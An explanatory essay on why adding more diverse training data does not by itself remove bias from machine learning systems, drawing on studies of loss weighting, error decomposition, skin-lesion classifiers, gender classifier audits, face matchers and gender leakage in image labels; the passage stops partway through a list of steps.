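# Why more diverse training data does not by itself remove bias from AI systems

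## What bias means here and what adding data can change

A machine learning system gets most of its behaviour from examples and only a little from instructions a programmer wrote. People call such a system biased when it makes more mistakes about one group of people than about another, or associates them with different occupations or traits. A common remedy is to collect more examples from the group that fares badly, and this has worked in some cases. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) describes how face recognition companies reduced errors that an outside audit had exposed by gathering more images of the people their products handled worst.

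Adding data does not always reduce bias, and Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use two hypothetical cases to show why. In the first, an engineer finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. She adds pictures of women until both sexes are equally represented, and the detector improves on women. In the second, her colleague trains a model on human assessors' ratings of job candidates, and it predicts that women are suitable much less often than men. He also adds many more women to the data, but the predictions do not change. More data helped the detector because it had too few examples of women, whereas the hiring model used ratings as a proxy for qualification, and the added ratings understated women's qualifications just as the original ones did.

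*Five views on the foundations of data science* calls the word "bias" almost useless because its meanings range from harmless statistical patterns to racism. Here it means a systematic difference in how a model treats or serves groups of people, either in its error rates or in what it associates with them.

### Learning by average loss

In supervised learning, the most common set-up, each training example pairs an input (a photograph, a test score, a sentence) with a label, the answer the model ought to give. The model uses adjustable numbers called parameters to predict the label from the input. A loss function scores the mismatch between prediction and label, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. An optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over all the examples. The model ends up with learned rules, which are regularities it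 picked up from the examples and applies to new inputs, whether or not anyone intended them.

That average contains a weighting. Sort the examples by group, write α for a group's share of the data and L for the average loss within the group, and with two groups A and B

average loss = α_A × L_A + α_B × L_B,

with one more term for each further group. (Rolf and colleagues write the loss over a whole population in the same way, using each group's share of the population.) Suppose A supplies 90% of the examples and B 10%. Lowering A's loss by one point lowers the average by 0.9, while lowering B's by one point lowers it by 0.1. A change to the parameters that gains A one point is therefore worth making, by this measure, as long as it costs B less than nine.

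The weights matter mainly when the groups need different parameter settings, or when B has too few examples to determine which settings it needs. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls the result representation disparity, which means a low average loss but a high loss for some small group, such as speakers with a minority accent using a speech recogniser. The paper also shows that the disparity can grow by itself. In its simulation, two groups of 1,000 users began with similar, high accuracy, and users left in proportion to the errors they met. Chance differences left one group slightly smaller, retraining then favoured the larger one, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data. So a dataset that starts balanced may not stay balanced if the model's own users supply the data.

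### Error rates, shares and associations

Unequal error rates between groups are the most familiar form of bias. A false negative is a "no" where the label is "yes", such as a missed smile, and a false positive is the reverse. A group can have a higher rate of one error than other groups and a lower rate of the second.

Two other measures concern who appears and with what label. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, define them for data as follows. Representation bias is the gap between a group's share of the examples and a chosen target share. Association bias is

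|E[y | s=1] − E[y | s=0]|,

where s is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, y is 1 when a given label such as "pilot" applies, and E is the average. In words, it is the difference between how often the label occurs inside the group and outside it. (With several groups or labels, they take the largest such gap.) Putting the model's outputs in place of the labels gives the same measures for a model.

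Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, 800 of men and 200 of women, and the target is an equal split. The share of women is 0.20, so the representation bias is |0.20 − 0.50| = 0.30. If 160 of the men (20%) and 8 of the women (4%) are labeled "pilot", the association bias is |0.04 − 0.20| = 0.16.

Adding photographs of women can remove one bias and leave the other. If someone adds 600 from the same source, and 4% of these women are also pilots, the collection has 800 men and 800 women. The representation bias is then zero, but the association bias is still 0.16. If someone instead adds 40 photographs of women pilots to the original 1,000, 48 of the 240 women are pilots, which is 20%. This removes the association bias, but women still make up only 23% of the pictures.

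Error rates are also distinct from association bias. A model that labelled all 1,000 original photographs correctly would have no error gap but would still have an association bias of 0.16.

Someone also has to choose the target. Varoquaux (2024), in *When AIs must overcome the data*, describes bias as a gap between the available data and the behaviour one wants. By that definition, no dataset is unbiased in itself. Suresh and Guttag give the example of image search. Women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, but an accurate count can't settle whether results for "CEO" should match that figure, because that is a question about harm and values.

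### Where a gap in error rates comes from

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) give a more exact account of what added data can do for error rates. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, they split each group's expected error into three parts. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training a model on each.

- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, given the features on record and the person's group.
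- Bias, in the narrower sense that statisticians use, is the loss from the difference between that best prediction and the typical prediction of the trained models. "Model bias" is a safer name for it here.
- Variance is the loss from the scatter of the individual models around their typical prediction, because each happened to get different examples.

A group's error is the sum of the three, and the gap between two groups is

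|(noise_A − noise_B) + (model bias_A − model bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|.

(When the loss just counts right and wrong answers, the terms need weights that can be negative, since a stray prediction is sometimes right where the typical one is wrong.)

Suppose the error is 6% for group A (4 points of noise, 1 of model bias and 1 of variance) and 18% for group B (4 of noise, 5 of model bias and 9 of variance). The gap is 12 points. Collecting far more examples from B might cut its variance from 9 points to 1, which would narrow the gap to 4. Those 4 points come from the difference in model bias and would remain however much data was collected. Removing them requires a model flexible enough to fit both groups. Where noise differs between the groups, the remedy is to measure something else about people. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise is unequal, no model can close the gap unless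 it gets additional information or performs worse than the best possible predictor.

More data clearly helped in some of their experiments. When predicting ratings from the text of book reviews, they estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the gap entirely. Results were more mixed when they used US census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. The model missed 45% of the women who did and 39% of the men. Going from 1,000 training examples to 10,000 cut the gap in false negatives by 40%. But when they extended the fitted curves to unlimited data of the same kind, a false-negative gap of about 0.04 remained, along with a false-positive gap of about 0.08, roughly the same as the existing one.

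They also found that part of the problem was among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, perhaps because the recorded features predict men's managerial pay better than women's. Finer job categories might help, but adding more rows with the same coarse categories probably wouldn't.

Rolf and colleagues fit a similar curve, in which a group's error is roughly

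σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ.

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the number from everybody, and the other letters are constants to estimate. The middle term accounts for what a group gains from other people's data. The last term, δ, is the error that remains no matter how much data we add. For example, if we ignore the middle term and set σ² = 1, p = ½ and δ = 0.05, a group with 100 examples has an error of 15%, with 400 it has 10%, and with 10,000 it has 6%. The first 300 extra examples reduce the error by 5 percentage points, while the next 9,600 reduce it by 4.

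Random labeling errors raise the measured error, but Suresh and Guttag point out that with enough data the model still converges on the rule it would have learned from correct labels. Errors that consistently run in one direction for one group don't average out this way, and only better labels correct them. The three-part split doesn't reveal these errors either, and Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in labels. If assessors underrated women in both the training data and the test data, a model that repeats their ratings appears accurate. The same is true of a health risk score that learns to predict spending instead of illness.

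### One cut-off for two groups

A small constructed example illustrates model bias, the least intuitive of the three parts. People in groups A and B take a test, and scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The right answer is "yes" for members of A who score above 50 and members of B who score above 60. The model receives only the score and must choose one cut-off for everyone.

Let the cut-off be c, somewhere between 50 and 60. The model wrongly rejects members of A who score between 50 and c, which is (c − 50)% of A, and wrongly accepts members of B who score between c and 60, which is (60 − c)% of B. Raising c by one point increases A's error rate by one percentage point and reduces B's by the same amount. Cut-offs below 50 or above 60 are not worth considering, because they produce more errors for both groups than the nearer end of the range.

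| Mix of A and B in the training data | Best single cut-off | Errors in A | Errors in B | Average error on that mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 50 | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 50:50 | any from 50 to 60 | c − 50 | 60 − c | 5% |
| 40:60 | 60 | 10% | 0% | 4% |

With a 90:10 mix, B carries all the error, and once B makes up more than half the data, A carries all of it. With a 50:50 mix, every cut-off from 50 to 60 has the same average error of 5%, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor any of them. In a real sample, a handful of extra people from one group with scores in the fifties would determine which cut-off is chosen. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the same jump with a median. If half the people are at −1 and half at 1, the best single estimate moves all the way to −1 as soon as the group there is slightly larger.

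The two error rates add up to at least 10% in every row. Balancing only moves errors between the groups. A designer who wanted to protect the worse-off group could minimize the higher of the two error rates by setting the cut-off at 55. That gives each group a 5% error rate, but in a population that is 90% A it raises the average error from 1% to 5%.

The error is all model bias. It isn't variance, because it doesn't depend on sample size, and it isn't noise as Chen and colleagues define it, because score and group together determine the right answer. A model that also receives group membership, or another feature that separates A from B, can apply both cut-offs and make no errors.

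Suresh and Guttag describe a medical counterpart, which they call aggregation bias. Doctors use HbA1c, a blood measure, to diagnose and monitor diabetes, but its levels differ in complex ways across ethnicities and sexes. They write that a single model for predicting complications is therefore unlikely to be best for any group, "even if they are equally represented in the training data". Training a separate model for each group doesn't necessarily help. When Chen and colleagues tried it in preliminary tests, errors rose in both groups because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

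Whether it is acceptable to use the feature depends on the decision. Suresh and Guttag contrast medicine, where sex and race can matter for reading a patient's symptoms, with hiring, where the law forbids taking gender or ethnicity into account. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* (2021) lists social risks on both sides. Leaving demographic data out can hide discrimination and make a group invisible to institutions that matter to it, while collecting the data can intrude on privacy, expand surveillance and entrench categories that misdescribe people. A designer can defensibly decline to use the feature, but with these scores that means 10 points of error shared between the two groups.

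### Rules that conflict

The example shows one kind of conflict between rules. At a score of 55, A's records are labeled "yes" and B's are labeled "no", so a model that receives only the score gets contradictory answers for the same input. It can predict the majority answer or, if it outputs probabilities, report the proportion of each. More examples make the estimated proportions more precise but don't resolve the contradiction. An input that distinguishes the cases would help, as would someone deciding which answer should count.

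A true rule can also conflict with a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. For instance, if a dataset pools chest X-rays from two hospitals with different rates of disease, any mark that identifies the hospital becomes such a cue. While the cue and the disease occur together, the true rule and the shortcut both fit the examples and have nearly the same loss. They give different answers only on new inputs where the cue and the disease don't match. Adding examples of this kind helps, but adding another 10,000 in which the cue and the disease match does not.

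Requirements for a dataset can also conflict before any model is trained on it. Suppose that pictures can only be removed from the earlier set of 800 men and 200 women, not added. Keeping all 200 women and 200 of the men, 8 of them pilots, meets both the half-and-half target and the demand for equal shares of pilots, but it discards 600 of the 1,000 pictures. If the project needs to keep 900, no selection meets all the requirements.

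Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found a similar problem at scale. They explain that separating "pilot" from "man" in the data may not be enough, because cockpits resemble machines and the data may link machines with men elsewhere. So they also balanced a list of proxies, features that carry information about a group without naming it. This reduced representation bias in the models but made association bias harder to reduce, probably because the added constraints competed with the original ones, though the researchers didn't establish the cause.

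### Is bias mainly a data problem?

In 2020 PULSE, a program that turns blurry pictures into sharp ones, converted a low-resolution photograph of Barack Obama into a white man's face. The AI researcher Yann LeCun attributed this to the training data, as Loukides (2020) recounts in *Power, Harms, and Data*, and an argument followed about whether the data was the only cause.

The strong form of LeCun's position rests on the fact that the usual loss function has no term for race or sex and treats every example alike. If the mix of examples changes, as in the table of cut-offs, the same procedure puts the other group at a disadvantage. The position can cover labels and recorded features as well as the number of people in each group, since they are data too. With enough people, correct labels, the relevant features and a flexible model, variance and model bias both shrink towards zero, and the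 only error left comes from what nobody could have predicted.

There is decent evidence that more diverse training data can reduce bias. Rolf and colleagues found that giving small groups extra weight during training can help, but that the composition of the dataset was the most consistent determinant of performance. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) calls demographic make-up "a decisive factor". In that work, a face dataset built to fill demographic gaps cut the largest difference between racial groups in true-positive rate (the share of "yes" cases a model gets right) by more than half, but did not eliminate it.

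The best-known reply, Hooker's *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021), is partly practical. Resampling or reweighting data requires knowing in advance which sensitive features cause the harm, and having full labels for those features and all their proxies. This is usually infeasible for large collections of images or text.

The other part is that model design is also a cause of bias, because changing it changes the gap between groups even when the data stays fixed. Engineers compress models by deleting parameters or storing them with less precision, and experiments by Hooker and colleagues found that this reduces accuracy disproportionately for rare groups. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits what a model can leak about any one person, limits the influence of individual examples and adds random noise. Google PAIR's *Can a Model Be Differentially Private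 and Fair?* describes lower accuracy on underrepresented subgroups as a side effect, and Hooker cites measurements of this effect on darker-skinned faces and on tweets in African-American English. Models also learn rare and difficult features late in training, so stopping early reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others.

This refutes the claim that a model merely mirrors its data. It is weaker evidence against the claim that data matters most, because Hooker's examples mainly involve groups that were already scarce, and someone who holds the data view can answer that design only amplifies the scarcity. That answer is harder to apply to the two cut-offs, because neither group is scarce at 50:50 and the errors remain until someone changes what the model receives. The missing column could also be called a data problem, but only if the term covers choosing what to record and what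 to let the model use, which are design decisions. Suresh and Guttag's later version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), objects to the phrase "data is biased" on similar grounds, because the phrase treats data as fixed and separate from the process that produced it.

Practitioners want to know in advance whether a particular batch of new data will help. *Position* (2026), which calls for a science of how models change during training, argues that nobody can yet determine which changes to the data would produce a desired behaviour, so attempts at fairness remain trial and error.

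Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) report a partial test in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* They gave partly trained models further training on datasets of constant size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. For some groups, the share made no difference. A chest X-ray model, for example, did equally well on old patients whether or not the further training included any. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training included none from that source.

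The distance between the model's internal representations of the two groups, among examples with the same label, predicted which of these would happen better than a group's scarcity in the earlier data or its poor starting accuracy, neither of which was reliable. When the representations overlap, examples from one group teach the model nearly as much about the other. With two large radiology models, balancing by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average group accuracy by about three points. However, these experiments changed the mix of examples while keeping the total fixed, and Alloula and colleagues leave open what happens when the dataset grows.

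## Face and skin images where groups were missing from the data

Collecting more diverse data is most likely to help when a model's training data included almost no examples of a group. This was the case with dark skin for classifiers that tell skin cancers from harmless lesions. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first public test set with biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin, compiled from the records of Stanford's clinics.

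The Diverse Dermatology Images collection has 656 photographs of lesions that doctors biopsied between 2010 and 2020, so a laboratory result backs every label. Its creators graded skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (very light) to VI (very dark). The collection has 208 images of light skin (I–II), 241 of medium skin (III–IV) and 207 of dark skin (V–VI). The creators matched the light and dark sets as closely as they could on diagnosis, age, sex and date of the photograph.

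They then ran three existing classifiers on the images. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

| Classifier | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after fine-tuning | Dark skin, after fine-tuning |
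|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

DeepDerm performed no better than chance on dark skin. With the decision thresholds from its original tests, it detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. ModelDerm detected 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin, or about six of 48.

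The last two columns show the successful part of the study, in which Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned two of the classifiers, meaning that they trained them further on part of the new collection. They couldn't retrain ModelDerm because they could access it only through an online interface. They used 60% of the images for training, 20% to choose which version of the model to keep and 20% for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits. Training on roughly 390 photographs, about 125 of them of dark skin, was enough to close the gap, and it also raised accuracy on light skin.

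Each of those test sets had only about 40 images of dark skin, with perhaps ten cancers among them, so the slightly higher scores on dark skin don't mean much. The new training images also came from the same clinics and the same kind of camera as the test images, which probably explains some of the gain in both groups.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers had tried to fix DeepDerm without new images, using three training methods designed to even out performance between groups. Gaps of 0.13 to 0.16 remained, and they took this as a further sign that the missing images were the problem. That is plausible, but it was a fairly weak test of whether training methods alone could close the gaps, because the methods grouped images by source and by whether the lesion was cancerous, and did not use the patients' skin tone.

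### Labels and diseases in the skin images

The new images had unusually good labels, which matters to anyone hoping to repeat the result at lower cost. In many dermatology datasets, the labels come from doctors judging lesions from photographs. When Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists to do this, their majority vote caught 93% of the common cancers on light skin and 62% of those on dark skin. A developer who added thousands of photographs of dark skin with labels of this kind would risk teaching the model that some cancers are harmless. A larger collection wouldn't average these errors out, just as it wouldn't for the assessors' ratings of job candidates.

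It's less clear how much of the original gap came from skin tone. Diagnoses were loosely matched in places, and 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin were of common types, compared with 16 of the 48 on dark skin. When the researchers left out uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared (0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark). The other two classifiers still had gaps of 0.09 and 0.13, though 16 cancers on dark skin is a small sample for any of these comparisons.

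Later work also points to a smaller effect. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a systematic review, pools earlier results and finds an AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin, which its authors attribute largely to imbalanced training data. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) reports a small effect of skin tone in the Stanford images themselves, and examines whether changes in the mix of diseases explain more of classifiers' loss of accuracy in new clinics than skin tone does.

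The three classifiers in the Stanford study had scored between 0.88 and 0.94 on their original tests, so their scores fell by 0.2 to 0.3 even on light skin, about twice the gap between skin tones. Adding photographs of dark skin can't make up for a drop that also occurs on light skin. To reverse it, a developer would need images of rarer diseases and photographs like the ones clinics take.

### How fast a group's error falls

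A large gain from about 125 images fits the curve of Rolf and colleagues, in which a group's first examples help it most. One of their tests used images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a large public collection, with patients grouped by age. They kept the total number of training images constant and varied the share from patients aged 55 or over. Error across the whole population rose sharply when that share fell below about 20% but hardly changed over the middle of the range.

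For older patients, the fitted error shrank in proportion to n^−0.20, where n is the number of images of older patients. At that rate, doubling the number of images cuts the error by 13%, and halving the error takes 32 times as many images. Images of younger patients barely reduced the error for older patients, although the error for younger patients did fall with images from outside their group. Rolf and colleagues caution against taking such exponents literally, because quite different values fit the same data about equally well.

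They also used the curve to work out how large a small group's share of the data ought to be. Suppose a group makes up a fraction γ of the population, and its error falls with its own examples as σ² / n^p. Then the average error over the whole population is lowest when the group's share of the training data is proportional to

(γσ²)^(1/(p+1)).

For example, take two groups with the same σ² and p = 1, where the smaller group is 10% of the population. The square roots of 0.10 and 0.90 are about 0.32 and 0.95, so the smaller group should supply 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.95), or 25%, of the examples. A developer who cares only about the average should therefore make the group's share of the data two and a half times its share of the population. If the group supplied only 10% of the examples, one more example from it would lower its error about 81 times as much as one more from the larger group would lower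 that group's error. The smaller group has a ninth of the larger group's weight in the average, so the extra example would still lower the average more if it came from the smaller group.

The model is based on the assumption that extra data never hurts, which was false for the skin images. ISIC pools several studies, and the largest, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of harmless lesions. When Rolf and colleagues left SONIC out, AUC on the images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. They suspect that the different proportion of cancers was partly responsible.

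### Gender classifiers before and after an audit

In the best-known case, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Two standard test sets of the time were 80% and 86% lighter-skinned people, so a program could fail on darker skin and still get a good overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set balanced by gender and skin type. On it, the programs' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

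Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the original May 2017 measurements in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Errors on lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly, and overall error fell by 6 to 8 points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% on darker-skinned women and made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

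This is probably the strongest real-world evidence that a company can reduce such a gap within months. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training data. IBM and Microsoft both stressed training data when they announced their updates, but outsiders couldn't see what was in the new datasets or what else had changed in the models.

The companies may also have tuned their products to this one test. They didn't have the photographs, but the 2018 paper gave enough detail for others to build a similar set, and IBM did. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, whereas the repeat audit found 16.97%. Most of the difference seems to come from the scoring, since IBM counted only predictions made with more than 99% confidence.

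### Face matchers trained on seven gender mixes

Recognising a person requires much finer distinctions than guessing their gender. A face matcher converts each photograph into a list of numbers, scores how similar two lists are, and accepts the pair as the same person if the score is above a threshold. It can wrongly accept photographs of two different people (a false match) or wrongly reject two photographs of the same person (a false non-match). Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

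To compare matchers, researchers usually set the threshold to give a fixed false accept rate, then measure the true accept rate, which is the share of genuine pairs (two photographs of the same person) that score above that threshold. A false accept rate of 0.001% means that one in every 100,000 pairs of different people is accepted. In a test with a million pairs of different women, the threshold is therefore set so that exactly ten of them pass. If 850 out of 1,000 genuine pairs then score above it, the true accept rate is 85%. A few strangers who look very alike can push the threshold up and cause many genuine pairs to fail.

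Women usually do worse than men on this measure, and a common explanation is that the training data has too few of them. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer put this to the test by training 42 matchers. They used two collections of photographs from the web, both with more men than women. VGGFace2 has about 3 million images of 8,600 people, and MS1MV2, which its curators cleaned by hand, has nearly 6 million of 86,000 people. From each they made seven training sets with different mixes of men and women, and they trained on every set with three loss functions:

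- Softmax loss is the standard choice, and trains the model to name the person in each training photograph.
- Triplet loss pulls two photographs of the same person together and pushes a photograph of someone else away.
- Combined margin loss is a newer variant of the first, and demands a clear separation between people.

One of the seven sets was the full collection, and another had equal numbers of men and women. The researchers created the second by removing men at random from the first, so both sets had the same photographs of women. The table gives true accept rates on the African-American part of MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photographs. The gap is the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

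| Loss and training collection | Women, full set | Women, balanced set | Gap, full set | Gap, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, VGGFace2 | 70.08% | 84.77% | 21.30 | 9.83 |
| Softmax, MS1MV2 | 83.19% | 84.28% | 11.65 | 13.30 |
| Triplet, VGGFace2 | 59.27% | 63.01% | 23.11 | 18.74 |
| Triplet, MS1MV2 | 84.17% | 85.28% | 10.86 | 9.07 |
| Combined margin, VGGFace2 | 86.68% | 82.76% | 9.25 | 10.55 |
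| Combined margin, MS1MV2 | 99.70% | 99.59% | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Balancing shrank the gap in three of the six experiments and widened it in the other three. In the first, it cut the gap by more than half, and even the men's rate rose, from 91% to 95%, although the model had half a million fewer photographs of men. In the last, the gap was already tiny and grew slightly. Judging balancing from either experiment alone would be misleading. Each combination was trained only once (seven sets, three losses and two collections make 42 runs), so chance may account for some of the smaller changes.

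Although the gap was only 0.23 points, the best matcher still rejected women's genuine pairs about four times as often as men's (0.30% against 0.07%). MORPH is also an easy test, with even lighting and people facing the camera. On IJB-B, a set of web images and videos of celebrities, the same matcher accepted 52% of the men's genuine pairs and only 26% of the women's. Balancing narrowed that gap from 27 points to 18, but it made the results worse for both groups, lowering the men's rate to 40% and the women's to 22%.

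### The mix that came closest to equal accuracy

The other five training sets had the same total number of people and photographs, and ranged from all women to all men. With combined margin loss and MS1MV2, the most accurate pairing, an even mix of women and men left women 1.28 points behind men on the African-American test set. The gap was smallest, at 0.58 points, when 75% of the training data was female, and this mix also gave the smallest gap on the other three test sets. When the data included only women, women scored higher than men because the men's rate dropped to 94.8%.

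A developer could pick a mix that makes the two rates nearly equal, but that mix would usually be neither half and half nor the most accurate. On this test set, the 75% female mix gave the best results for women. The 75% male mix had a slightly higher average, 99.18% against 99.14%, but the difference is too small to support much of a conclusion. On other test sets, results for women were sometimes better with fewer women in the data.

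The most surprising results came from the all-female training sets. With softmax loss and VGGFace2, a matcher trained only on women accepted 63% of the genuine pairs of African-American women. Replacing a quarter of the women in the training set with men raised the figure to 78%. Across all tests of this kind, accuracy for women was highest with all-female data in only 6 of 24 cases, while accuracy for men was highest with all-male data in 20 of 24. Training on photographs of men evidently helped these models recognise women, while training on photographs of women helped much less with recognising men. Albiero and colleagues don't explain the difference.

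These experiments removed men, or exchanged women for men within a fixed total. None added women to a collection. They are good evidence against treating a 50:50 mix as a goal, but weaker evidence about what would happen if someone photographed another 20,000 women.

### Hair and the visible face

The photographs in the test might explain the gap if the number of women in the training data doesn't. A matcher works on a small picture cropped to the face, and hair across the face hides details that could help identify the person. In the MORPH dataset, hair typically fills 40% to 50% of the cropped picture for white women, and under 20% for most men.

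*The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier studies by the same research group that used test images in which faces took up an equal share of the picture for men and women. Those studies offered an explanation for why two photographs of the same woman tend to get too low a similarity score. They found no clear cause for why pairs of different women still scored higher than pairs of different men, which leads to false matches. The researchers could only speculate that women's faces are naturally more alike.

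Bhatta and colleagues suspected that face area was too crude a measure, because it ignores beards and baldness. A bearded man and a clean-shaven man look less alike than two clean-shaven men do, so facial hair helps a matcher to tell men apart. Their software found facial hair in 90% of the images of African-American men in MORPH and in almost none of the women's. (It overcounted: of 100 clean-shaven African-American men, it labelled only 32 correctly.)

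They therefore dropped every image with a bald head or facial hair. Then they paired each woman's photograph with the man's photograph whose hair covered the most similar region, and kept the pair only if the regions overlapped by at least 80%. They measured the gap with d-prime, the distance between the men's and women's score distributions relative to their spread, where 0 means no gap.

For African-American faces, controlling for hair reduced the gap between men and women in ArcFace, a widely used face matcher, from 0.51 to 0.13 for pairs of different people and from 0.28 to almost nothing for pairs of the same person. A second matcher, which Albiero and colleagues had trained on equal numbers of men and women, had much the same problem. Its gaps were 0.41 and 0.38, and controlling for hair reduced them to 0.09 and 0.04. The results were less consistent for white faces, where ArcFace's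 gap for pairs of different people fell by only a quarter.

The matching discarded most of the photographs, leaving 2,127 of the almost 25,000 images of African-American women. Most of the remaining women appeared only once, so there were few pairs of photographs of the same person to compare. The smaller sample alone is unlikely to have produced the change, because when the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of the same size, the gap for pairs of different people stayed near its original value.

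This does not prove that the matchers are fair. Hair may explain why they fail women more often, but women at airport gates still have their own hair, and the gates still fail them more often than men. The gap also narrowed partly because the selected men had no beards, which in practice help the matchers tell men apart.

More recent evidence comes from FHIBE, a Sony AI dataset of 10,318 photographs of people who gave their consent and were paid. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues tested three face verification models on it, including ArcFace. All three were less accurate for people who use the pronouns she/her, which the researchers traced to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. Face detection models, which only locate faces in a picture, did better on people who use she/her. For one of them, RetinaFace, this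 was partly because bald heads made faces harder to find.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that developers could make a matcher robust to changes of hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs from particular groups, some of which may experience that collection as surveillance. Neither they nor Bhatta and colleagues trained a matcher this way, so it is unknown how much it would help. The training might well require new data, such as photographs of the same women with their hair up, down, short and covered. These would directly train a model to ignore hair, which one photograph each of many more women would not do.

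People can use results like these as an excuse not to invest in data for marginalised groups, a danger Alloula and colleagues raise about their own work on when balance matters. That could do harm in cases like the skin images, where missing photographs did seem to be a large part of the problem.

### Changing the model instead

The table of accept rates also shows that, with the full VGGFace2 collection, changing the loss function from softmax to combined margin cut the gap from 21.3 points to 9.25. That was a slightly larger reduction than balancing produced, and it didn't require removing any photographs. The women's rate rose from 70% to 87%.

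In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Sukthanker and colleagues (2023) argue that a network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, is itself a source of bias. They kept the training photographs fixed and ran an automated search over architectures and training settings together for models that were both accurate and fair across groups. On VGGFace2 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the search found models that beat the usual architectures on both counts, even when those architectures had standard bias-reduction methods added.

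Like Hooker's examples, this shows that design affects the gap, but it does not show what effect better photographs would have had. The approach is attractive mainly because it requires no new photographs, but it does require group labels to measure the gap and a lot of computing to train the candidate models.

### False matches in systems that police use

A deployed system normally applies one threshold to everyone, so a group whose members score high against each other will get more false matches. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that, in one-to-one matching, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African-American women often had the highest rates. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have the large gap between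 Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data may matter, but NIST did not investigate causes.

The problem has persisted in working systems. In December 2025 the UK Home Office published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of an algorithm that police used to search their national photo database. At one of the lower threshold settings, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, about 25 times as high.

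## Photographs balanced by gender that still taught stereotypes

The main worry with face matchers is unequal error rates. Programs that name the objects or activities in a photograph can also develop association bias, such as linking handbags with women and skateboards with men. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tested a remedy on two public collections, choosing training photographs so that every label appeared equally often with each sex. The sex of the people in the pictures could still be predicted from the trained models' outputs.

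COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object, often several to a picture. imSitu contains photographs of people doing things, each labelled with one verb, such as "cooking". The researchers took gender from COCO's captions and from imSitu's notes on who performs the action, so their gender labels had only two categories and reflected how other people perceived the person pictured.

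*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), by some of the same researchers, had shown that models can exaggerate the associations in their data, an effect called bias amplification. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, women in imSitu are shown cooking twice as often as men, and a trained model predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men. The 2017 method compared how often each label occurred with each gender in the training data and in the predictions, so it needed a model that predicts gender as well as the label. Most image classifiers don't output gender, so Wang and colleagues developed a measure that doesn't require gender predictions.

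### Guessing gender from a list of objects

They call the measure leakage, and it takes three steps.

1. Train a small network, the attacker, to guess a person's gender from the correct labels alone, without the picture. On unseen examples, half of them men, guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right 67.7% of the time on COCO.
2. Train another attacker on the outputs of the object classifier, which itself never received anyone's gender. This one was right 70.5% of the time.
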